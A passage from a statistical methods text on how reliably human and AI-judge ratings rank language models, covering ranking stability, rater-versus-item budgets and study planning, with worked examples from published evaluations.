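A ranking is right only if every pair of models is in the right order, so the whole ranking can't be more likely to be right than its least certain pair. If four models have universe scores of 4.0, 3.8, 3.6 and 3.4, the invented evaluation with shared raters ranks each pair of neighbours correctly 74% of the time, models two places apart 90% of the time, and the best and worst 97% of the time. It ranks all four correctly only 33% of the time, and only 17% of the time with separate panels.

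Most of these failures are small. With shared raters, about one of the six pairs is in the wrong order on average, usually two models next to each other in the ranking. Kendall's tau, a common measure of how closely two rankings match, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, so it ranges from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Its expected value here is 0.67 with shared raters and 0.44 with separate panels.

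Urbano and Marrero (2016), in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, used the same reasoning for search engines. If $p_{ij}$ is the chance that systems $i$ and $j$ are in the wrong order, the expected tau for $m$ systems is

$$E(\tau) = 1 - \frac{4}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j} p_{ij}$$

Urbano and Marrero estimated each $p_{ij}$ from the two systems' differences on individual search topics, and tested the method on 30,000 simulated collections for which they knew the true order. The estimated tau was off by about 0.035 on average with 50 topics and about 0.065 with 10. The estimates tended to be too high, especially with few topics. Urbano and Marrero considered only the choice of topics, so anyone applying the method to human ratings has to add the error from raters and wordings. Urbano's R package *gt4ireval* (2017) converts generalizability estimates into an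 expected tau.

Models at the ends of a ranking often keep their places while those in the middle move. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, used automated scoring instead of human raters to rank eight models by how consistently they described the structure of prompts, then resampled the prompts many times and recalculated the ranking. The bottom two models kept their exact places in 99% and 86% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. Sarkar could therefore identify the worst model with confidence but not the best.

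Human ratings of translations show the same pattern. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored nine translation systems and a human translator from 0 to 100, with one, two, three or four translations on screen at once. The systems Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb were never more than 0.8 points apart, and Algharb led in one of the four arrangements. The human translator came fifth when raters saw one translation at a time, tied for fourth with two, and came third with three or four. The two weakest systems stayed at the bottom throughout, at least four points apart. Average scores were about seven points higher with two translations on screen than with one, but the shift affected all the contestants, so it had little effect on their order.

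### Stable ranking probability

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* which ways of organising human ratings produce the same ranking when the evaluation is repeated. They had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents, from English into German by 15 systems and into Chinese by 13. Each set of systems included a human translation. A formula turned the number, type and severity of the errors into a score. Three raters judged every system's translation of each document, which produced nearly 140,000 scores for short passages.

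Riley and colleagues drew subsets of ratings from this collection to imitate many smaller studies with the same design, then compared the studies in pairs. A pair is stable if every statistically significant difference between systems in the first study points the same way in the second, whether or not it is significant there. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs that are stable. A single reversal makes a pair unstable, so the measure depends mostly on systems of similar quality. Kendall's tau varied little between designs because most systems were easy to tell apart.

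Under this definition, a study that finds no significant differences always passes, because it yields no predictions that a repeat could contradict. Readers therefore also need to know how many significant differences the studies found.

Riley and colleagues tested three features of study design that affect how raters' differences enter the ranking.

- **Grouping.** In some simulated studies, one rater scored all the systems' translations of a given document. For German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. Equal numbers cancel a rater's general severity, but only shared documents also cancel a rater's severity towards a particular text, which is the item × rater interaction.
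- **Workload.** For German, rankings were more stable when all the raters did equal amounts of work. For Chinese, they were more stable when a few raters did most of it.
- **Normalisation.** Subtracting each rater's mean score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation made rankings somewhat more stable in well-designed studies. It helped most when the researchers had not grouped the translations or had divided the work unequally.

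Riley and colleagues attribute the conflicting results on workload to differences in how the raters disagreed. Pairs of Chinese raters had a tau of 0.85 for the systems' overall ranking but 0.29 for single documents, compared with 0.69 and 0.40 for German. If raters agree about the systems overall, it makes little difference which of them does most of the rating. The simulation may also have favoured unequal workloads, because the Chinese documents came in two halves, each with its own three raters. If one rater does each half, two simulated studies will pick the same two people about one time in nine, and their ratings will then be identical if they cover the same documents. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal workloads, which is sensible when raters may favour different models.

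Their data were limited because all the raters were experienced professionals and each translation had only three ratings. They also point out that a stable ranking can be wrong. For example, raters who all overvalue long answers will produce the same mistaken order every time.

#### Later tests

*Contrastive ESA*, which Riley co-wrote, extends grouping by putting the translations side by side. Showing three at once cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds but hardly changed stability. Zouhar and colleagues measured stability as the average tau between the ranking from part of the data and the ranking from all of it. It was 0.802 with one translation on screen and 0.813 with three. In every arrangement the same rater scored all the translations of a document, over several screens if necessary, so this was not a new test of grouping. In a smaller trial with four systems of very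 different quality, stability was 0.96, which again suggests that the gaps between systems matter more than the screen layout.

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, study how a ranking changes when some raters are missing. They define stability as the expected tau between the ranking from all the raters and the ranking from a random subset. They mainly criticize majority voting, in which the label most raters choose becomes the verdict on a response. If two raters say "acceptable" and one says "unacceptable", losing one rater can change the verdict, and a few such changes can reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

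Their alternative estimates how each rater tends to mislabel good, middling and poor responses, and gives a response partial credit when its quality is uncertain. They prove that, under their assumptions, rankings from different subsets of raters become identical as the number of items grows. But they assume that a rater's errors depend only on the quality of the response, not on which model wrote it. The proof therefore doesn't cover model × rater interaction, the kind of rater disagreement that most threatens a ranking when all the models share raters.

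### A large gap with moderate agreement

When scores are far enough apart, the ranking can be stable even if raters agree only moderately. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI system built on GPT-5 with 17 practising hearing specialists. In each of 58 cases, 30 in Chinese and 28 in English, the AI and one of the specialists held separate text consultations with the same simulated patient. Two raters from a group of four scored each consultation on history-taking, communication, and diagnosis and management, without knowing whether the consultant was human.

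The ICC(2,1) for the overall score was 0.57, yet the AI scored higher than the humans in all 58 cases, averaging 4.30 against their 2.96 on a 5-point scale. Every rater put the AI first, by 0.64 to 2.34 points. When Li and colleagues left out each rater in turn, the gap stayed between 1.10 and 1.60.

The raters disagreed a lot about how much better the AI was. Their four margins ranged from 0.64 to 2.34 points, so the standard deviation must be at least 0.69. If raters' margins varied this much around an average of 0.3, about a third of raters would put the humans first, compared with only about 3% if the average were 1.35. With a true gap of 1.35, nearly any design in the invented evaluation would very likely rank the contestants correctly. The chance of the right order would be 99% even if each contestant had its own panel.

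The size of the gap is much less certain than the order. The published 95% interval, 1.15 to 1.54, implies a standard error of about 0.10, but it accounts only for the sampling of cases. If the four raters are also treated as a sample of audiologists, the differences between them alone give a standard error of at least 0.35. Some of those differences come from the cases each rater saw. The rater with the largest gap scored only Chinese consultations, where the AI's lead was bigger. Li and colleagues could not tell whether this rater was unusually severe or noticed more as a native speaker.

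The gap between the AI's and the humans' scores also inflates the ICC. It accounts for roughly 60% of the variance in the consultations' average scores, which means much of the raters' agreement was that the AI's consultations were better than the humans'. They probably agreed less about which of two AI consultations was better.

Leaving out raters can't test the rubric. Li and colleagues had used the same 21 questions to develop the AI's instructions, while the human audiologists never saw them. The researchers acknowledge this circularity. A rubric by another team might have produced a smaller gap, but the study doesn't show how much smaller.

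### What to report with a ranking

A ranking should include an interval for the difference between each pair of models that readers are likely to compare. In the invented evaluation, the 95% interval for a difference is the observed value plus or minus 0.60 points, so a lead of 0.3 is compatible with a true difference anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9. Intervals for the models' separate scores are a poor substitute. Each would be plus or minus 0.94 points, and two of them can overlap heavily even when the difference is clear, because the largest source of their error, the raters' severity, affects both scores alike.

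For more than a few models, a range of possible ranks is easier to read than a table of pairs. An evaluator can draw new samples of items and raters from the data, with replacement, recalculate the ranking each time and report the range that covers 95% of each model's ranks. Resampling only the items, as in Sarkar's computer-scored study, leaves out the raters' preferences. Resampling three raters includes them but understates their variance by about a third, so simulating from the estimated variance components is better for small panels. Neither method adds the error from a wording or occasion that the study did not vary. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* constructs such ranges, called rank-sets, by combining human choices between pairs of responses with an AI judge's choices. Given enough data, the sets contain the models' true ranks with a probability the evaluator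 chooses in advance.

Some translation researchers instead group systems into clusters that the ratings can distinguish. The number of clusters depends on how people rated. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the same eight systems formed four clusters under one existing rating procedure, five when the researchers applied a version of it themselves, and eight under their new one. The paper attributes the finer separation to using qualified annotators and giving them enough time. Separating all eight systems is a stronger claim than sorting them into four clusters, and whether a new panel would find the same eight clusters depends on whether the statistical test counted differences between raters as error.

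The evaluator should also publish the ranking with each rater left out, and each rater's own ranking. Leaving one person out of a panel of three removes only a third of the ratings, so the order may hold even if the raters disagree about the models. The raters' own rankings share no ratings, so readers can use them to see whether one rater's preferences decided the result.

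## How many raters and items a stable comparison needs

In a D study, the evaluator puts new numbers of items, raters, wordings and occasions into the error equations. The table shows the results for the invented evaluation, starting with its original design of 50 items, three raters, one wording and one occasion. The fourth column gives the chance of correctly ordering two models that truly differ by 0.2 points.

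| Design | Ratings per model | Generalizability coefficient | Chance of the right order | Dependability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 10 raters | 500 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 200 items | 600 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Four wordings | 150 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 10 raters and 200 items | 2,000 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

More than tripling the number of raters, or quadrupling the number of items, improves the ranking only a little, because most of the remaining error comes from using a single wording on a single occasion. Spreading the original 150 ratings over four wordings cuts the model × wording error from 0.02 to 0.005, which helps almost as much as collecting 2,000 ratings under one wording. The evaluator assigns about 12 items to each wording. Every rater uses that wording for all the models' responses to those items, so a strict wording still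 affects every model alike.

For a pass mark, extra raters help most, because differences in general severity are the largest source of absolute error.

These results depend on the variance components. If the model × rater variance were 0.30 instead of 0.03, the original design would have a coefficient of 0.42. Ten raters would raise it to 0.61, but 200 items would raise it only to 0.44 and four wordings only to 0.45.

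Kishore found a similar benefit from spreading ratings across raters and wordings in the simulated AI scores, where the single response was the object of measurement. Five repeated scores from one AI rater with one wording had a coefficient of .78. Four scores had a coefficient of .84 if they came from one rater with four wordings, and .88 if they came from two raters with two wordings each.

### A 95% chance of the right order

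The formula for the chance of the right order also works backwards. For a 95% chance, the true gap $d$ must be at least 1.645 times the standard error of the difference, so

$$\sigma^2(\delta) \le \frac{d^2}{2 \times 1.645^2}$$

A stable comparison of two models 0.2 points apart needs a relative error variance below about 0.0074. Using a single wording and a single occasion adds 0.025 on its own, so even with unlimited raters and items, the chance of ranking the two models correctly would not exceed 81%.

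A design that reaches the target has 240 items, 20 raters, ten wordings and five sessions. Three of the 20 raters score each item, so each rater scores 36 items.

| Source | Calculation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Model × item | 0.40 / 240 | 0.0017 |
| Model × rater | 0.03 / 20 | 0.0015 |
| Model × wording | 0.02 / 10 | 0.0020 |
| Model × occasion | 0.005 / 5 | 0.0010 |
| Residual | 0.60 / 720 | 0.0008 |
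| **Total** | | **0.0070** |

This takes 720 ratings per model. If 30 raters each scored 1,000 items under one wording in one session, they would produce 30,000 ratings per model but have only an 81% chance of ordering the two models correctly. With four models, each of the 20 raters gives 144 ratings, which would take just under five hours at two minutes each. The calculation assumes that anyone who rates an item rates every model's response to it, and that each session includes all the models.

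The limit is proportional to the square of the gap. For a gap of 0.5 points, the limit is 0.046, and the original design, at 0.047, almost meets it. For a gap of 0.1 points, the limit is 0.0018, a quarter of the limit for a gap of 0.2.

### Dividing a budget between raters and items

Suppose an evaluator can recruit fresh raters for every item from a large pool, and each of them rates all the models' responses to that item. With $n_i$ items and $k$ raters per item, the error from items and raters is

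$$\frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma^2_{mi} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mr} + \sigma^2_e}{k}\right)$$

The model × rater variance shrinks with the total number of ratings here, because no rater's taste affects more than one item.

Let $c_i$ be the cost of an item, which includes writing it and collecting the models' responses, and let $c_r$ be the cost of having one person rate those responses. A budget $B$ then pays for $B / (c_i + k c_r)$ items, and the error becomes

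$$\frac{1}{B}\,(c_i + k c_r)\left(\sigma^2_{mi} + \frac{\sigma^2_{mr} + \sigma^2_e}{k}\right)$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on $k$. One is $k c_r \sigma^2_{mi}$, which grows as raters use up money that could have paid for items. The other is $c_i(\sigma^2_{mr} + \sigma^2_e)/k$, which shrinks as each item's score becomes more precise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the cheapest number of raters per item is

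$$k = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{mr} + \sigma^2_e}{\sigma^2_{mi}} \times \frac{c_i}{c_r}}$$

With the invented components, the first ratio is 0.63 / 0.40. The best number of raters per item is about 1.3 if an item costs as much as one person's rating of it, and 2.5 if it costs four times as much. The formula does not include the budget, so an evaluator with more money should buy more items and keep the number of raters per item the same.

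Since $k$ has to be a whole number, it helps to know how much a poor choice increases the error variance. The next table shows this variance at a fixed budget, as a multiple of the lowest value in its column.

| Raters per item | Item costs one rating | Item costs four ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.53 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.47 | 1.52 |

Two raters per item is a good choice at either price. With two, the evaluator can also see when people disagree about the same response, whereas a single rater's misreading would go unnoticed.

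Using new raters for every item is realistic when the general public does the rating, but not when psychiatrists do. A small panel can still divide the items among its members, but this does not reduce the error that comes from members favoring some models over others. With 150 ratings per model, the coefficient is 0.68 if three raters all score the same 50 items, 0.71 if each scores a different 50, and 0.76 if 150 different people score one item each.

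The Stanford AIMS Lab describes how to choose the numbers of items and raters when every rater scores every item. For each budget, the analyst tries different combinations and keeps the one with the highest coefficient.

### How many raters one response needs

Few published studies report variance components for models, but many report an ICC for ratings of single responses. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the ICC for one rater into the ICC for the mean of $k$ raters:

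$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \times \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1) \times \text{ICC}_1}$$

With a single-rater ICC of 0.269, the formula gives 0.525 for the mean of three raters, as Jafari and colleagues reported for their psychiatrists. It also matches the results of the delusion study by Sterna and colleagues, where the ICC rose from 0.820 for one rater to 0.948 for the mean of four on the main scale, and from 0.280 to 0.609 on a psychoeducation scale.

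A reliability of 0.80 for the mean rating requires at least 4 × (1 − ICC) / ICC raters, where ICC is the intraclass correlation for a single rater. The table applies this formula to published figures, including those for the 27 clinicians in the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues.

| Study | What people rated | ICC for one rater | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterna and colleagues | Recognition of the delusion | 0.820 | 1 |
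| Sterna and colleagues | Emotional support | 0.365 | 7 |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Concerning behaviour | 0.31 | 9 |
| Sterna and colleagues | Psychoeducation | 0.280 | 11 |
| Jafari and colleagues | All eight factors together | 0.269 | 11 |
| Jafari and colleagues | Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 42 |

The same four students were enough to judge one quality of a response reliably, but judging another would have required several more students. The figure of 42 is the least certain, since it comes from only three psychiatrists, one of whom gave almost every response a 2. If few other psychiatrists read the rubric that way, a smaller panel would be enough. Clarifying the rubric might also cost much less than recruiting 39 more psychiatrists.

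These numbers apply to scoring individual responses, not to ranking models. In the invented evaluation, six raters would give each response a score with a reliability above 0.80. But with 50 items, one wording and one occasion, the coefficient for ranking models could not exceed 0.75, however many raters were used.

#### A check on a panel of medical teachers

*AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) reports the variance components needed to check this kind of projection. Ten teachers at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates set the pass mark for a 120-question exam. For each question, every teacher estimated what percentage of barely competent students would answer correctly. Questions were the object of measurement, and their variance was 58.94. The variance was 52.64 for teachers' general severity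 and 209.50 for the question × teacher interaction and residual combined.

The generalizability coefficient for $n$ teachers is therefore 58.94 / (58.94 + 209.50 / $n$). This gives 0.738 for the actual panel of ten, and for panels of four and 20 it agrees with the published projections of 0.530 and 0.849 to within 0.001. The match confirms the arithmetic, but testing the projections would require a new panel, because Kassab and colleagues calculated all three values from the same ten teachers.

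Their data also show how much the number of raters needed depends on the purpose. About 15 teachers would be enough to order the questions by expected difficulty with a coefficient of 0.80. The pass mark, however, is the average of all the estimates, and the teachers' averages ranged from 59% to 81%. With ten teachers, the standard error of the pass mark was 2.33 percentage points. Reducing this to one point would take about 55 teachers, because adding questions does almost nothing to reduce the error caused by differences in teachers' severity.

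### Studies that favour many raters per item

The budget formula above gives one to three raters per item, but several recent simulation studies recommend far more. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten are too few for many common measures, and that using up to 100 can be the better way to spend a fixed budget.

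They fitted probability distributions to seven existing datasets, because no public dataset has enough ratings per item to test such designs directly. One dataset contains 107,620 social media comments that people rated for toxicity. They used these distributions to simulate ratings of the same comments by humans and two models. Model A followed the same distribution as the humans, and model B followed a slightly distorted version. A good design should show that model A's ratings are closer to the humans' ratings.

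The best design depended on how Homan and colleagues measured closeness. One measure was the mean absolute error, the distance between a model's average rating of an item and the humans' average rating, averaged over all items. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item for the difference between A and B on this measure to be statistically significant. Another measure was the number of items on which A came closer than B. Adding items improved that comparison more than adding raters did.

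Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, with 1 to 500 people per item. The next table shows the smallest budget that distinguished the two models on each dataset and the best number of labels per item at that budget. Accuracy compares a model's most common label with the humans'. Total variation compares the full distributions of labels, so it also depends on whether 55% or 95% of people chose the majority label.

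| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Labels per item | Total variation: budget | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, changes of job | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

With accuracy as the metric, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five datasets. With a budget of 2,500 labels for toxic comments, model A had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one label per comment, but in only 23% with 250 labels on each of ten comments. With total variation as the metric, the best number of labels per item was always at least 40.

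In the Google Research blog post *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude from this work that no ratio of raters to items is perfect. They recommend using more items to check whether a model matches the majority, and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

The exact numbers may not suit other evaluations. The last entry in the table has 240 people label a single tweet. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because the simulated model's faults don't depend on a tweet's content, but a real model may fail on sarcasm or on one topic. The recommendation also depends on the statistical criterion. When Pandita and colleagues sought the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, the best number of labels per item for total variation fell to between one and eight. They have not tested the recommended designs on newly collected data because collecting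 it would have exceeded their budget.

#### The cost of reusing raters

Both sets of simulations treat the labels on different items as if they came from different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings from three datasets that identify the raters, rather than fitting distributions. They drew raters separately for each item in one version, which ignores each rater's habits across items, and kept each rater's labels together in the other.

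For toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, keeping raters together raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 labels to 1,000 for some measures and to 2,500 for others, including accuracy. For the DICES conversations, which every rater had judged, most budgets stayed the same but the evidence weakened, with the p-value for accuracy at 5,000 labels rising from 0.019 to 0.045. At 1,000 labels, the best number of raters per item for the mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100.

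A stable comparison also needed more labels when the two models were more similar. When the researchers altered 20% of model B's labels instead of 30%, and kept raters together, the number of labels needed on DICES rose from 1,000 to 2,500 for mean absolute error. For accuracy, even 50,000 labels were not enough.

Keeping raters together costs more because one person's habits then affect many labels at once.

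#### Why the recommendations differ

In all three studies, the models do the labelling and are judged against human ratings. In an appropriateness evaluation, people rate what the models wrote, and a model's score is its average rating. This difference reverses the advice, as an invented example shows.

Suppose ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 1, whether they come from people or from a model. Model A's average rating for each item matches people's, while model B's is always 0.3 points too high or too low. With one rating per item from a person and from each model, A differs from the human rating by 1.13 points on average and B by 1.15, so the two models are almost indistinguishable. With 100 ratings per item from people and from each model, averaging removes most of the random variation, and the distances become 0.11 and 0.30.

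Suppose instead that people rate the two models' responses, and B's universe score is 0.3 points higher than A's. The ratings are just as noisy, but the noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, so it averages out over items as well as over raters. The error from the model × item variance of 0.40 shrinks only with more items. The table shows the difference between the models in standard errors for two ways of allocating 2,500 human ratings (2,500 per model in the second task).

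| Design | Models imitate human ratings | People rate the models |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 items, one rating each | 1.2 | 9.0 |
| 25 items, 100 ratings each | 5.8 | 1.7 |

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that a large enough budget can be better spent on labelling new items than on relabelling old ones, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt their method to ratings of models' outputs by simulating the ratings each model receives and dropping the human standard, but they report no results for that case.

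Using many raters per item still makes sense when the goal is to measure how much people disagree. For example, a developer may want to know whether 5% or 40% of people find a particular response unsafe, and two ratings are too few to estimate that.

### Why no number fits every evaluation

Anand measured how much the number of judges needed varies between sets of test prompts, using AI judges in place of human raters. With 30 prompts and a target coefficient of 0.80, Arena-Hard needed two judges, AlpacaEval 2 needed seven and MT-Bench needed 25. All three comparisons used the same judges, rubric and scale, and nearly the same systems.

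The 25 for MT-Bench also depends on which judges are used and how they score. Anand's panel of nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. When the analysis covered only the six current-generation judges, five were enough. In a separate comparison on the same prompts, replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to three. Asking judges which of two responses was better, instead of scoring each one, made a single judge sufficient, though a response had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points when it came first. Human raters may not respond to these changes in the same way, but an evaluator could test the changes before paying for a larger panel.

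Human scoring of essays can need a much smaller panel than the psychiatrists' ratings do. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.81 with two human raters and two writing tasks. The objects of measurement were students, who may differ far more in writing ability than leading chatbots do in appropriateness.

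Researchers can aim for a high coefficient or a small detectable difference between systems, and these targets can favor different prompts. Anand also assembled a set of prompts that separated the systems especially well. With 30 prompts and one judge, this set had a coefficient of 0.70, compared with 0.46 for MT-Bench, but the smallest difference it could detect between two systems was 1.24 points, about twice MT-Bench's 0.63. The screened prompts spread the systems further apart but made their scores noisier. Choosing prompts this way also changes the universe of generalization, since prompts that separate systems well may not resemble what users usually write.

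### Planning a study

Planning starts with the decision the ratings are meant to support. The evaluator writes down whether the goal is to rank models or check them against a pass mark, which raters, items, wordings and occasions the result should generalize to, and the smallest gap between models that would matter. For example, a hospital might decide to pay more for a chatbot only if it scored at least 0.3 points higher than a cheaper one.

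A pilot then has to vary everything the final conclusion should cover. For example, six raters could score four models' responses to 40 items, with ten items under each of four wordings, for a total of 960 ratings. They would score some of the same responses again a few weeks later. Kishore recommends having two experts confirm beforehand that the wordings are equivalent. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* warns that a pilot's recommendations depend on which prompts and judges it included. It also reports that a small pilot gave the same broad guidance as a run eight times larger, but the judges were AI models, which can score far more material than people can.

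The analyst fits the mixed-effects equation to the pilot ratings. If the pilot had only one wording or one session, the analyst can try several plausible values for the missing variance component and see whether the preferred design changes.

The next step is to calculate the error and cost of many possible designs. *Hidden Measurement Error* does this for 360 versions of an AI-judged safety test. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five wordings and eight repeats, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost. A plot of error against cost makes such a plateau easy to see.

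Before choosing a design, the evaluator should check how uncertain the projections are. With four models and six raters, the model × rater component has 15 degrees of freedom. Even under ideal conditions, an estimate of 0.03 would have a 95% interval from about 0.016 to 0.072. If the plan allows 0.003 of relative error from this source, the estimate implies ten raters, but the interval implies anywhere from six to 24.

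The model variance is even less certain. With four models, an estimate of 0.10 is compatible with values from 0.03 to 1.4, so the coefficient for the original design could be from about 0.41 to 0.97. For this reason, Anand plans with the smallest detectable difference, 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)), which does not depend on the model variance. The interval for this difference was only about ±7% in Anand's data, but Anand estimated the error from 42 systems and nine judges, so a small pilot with human raters will be less precise.

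The term "smallest detectable difference" is also a little misleading, because when the true gap is exactly that size, random error will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the multiplier has to be 2.80 instead of 1.96, which raises the required true gap in the original invented design from 0.60 to 0.86 points.

If the pessimistic end of the interval implies more raters than the evaluator can afford, the study can proceed in stages. The evaluator might begin with ten raters, re-estimate the components from their ratings, and recruit more if the error is still too large. Before anyone sees the ranking, the evaluator should set a stopping rule based on the size of the error. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop as soon as their preferred model is ahead.
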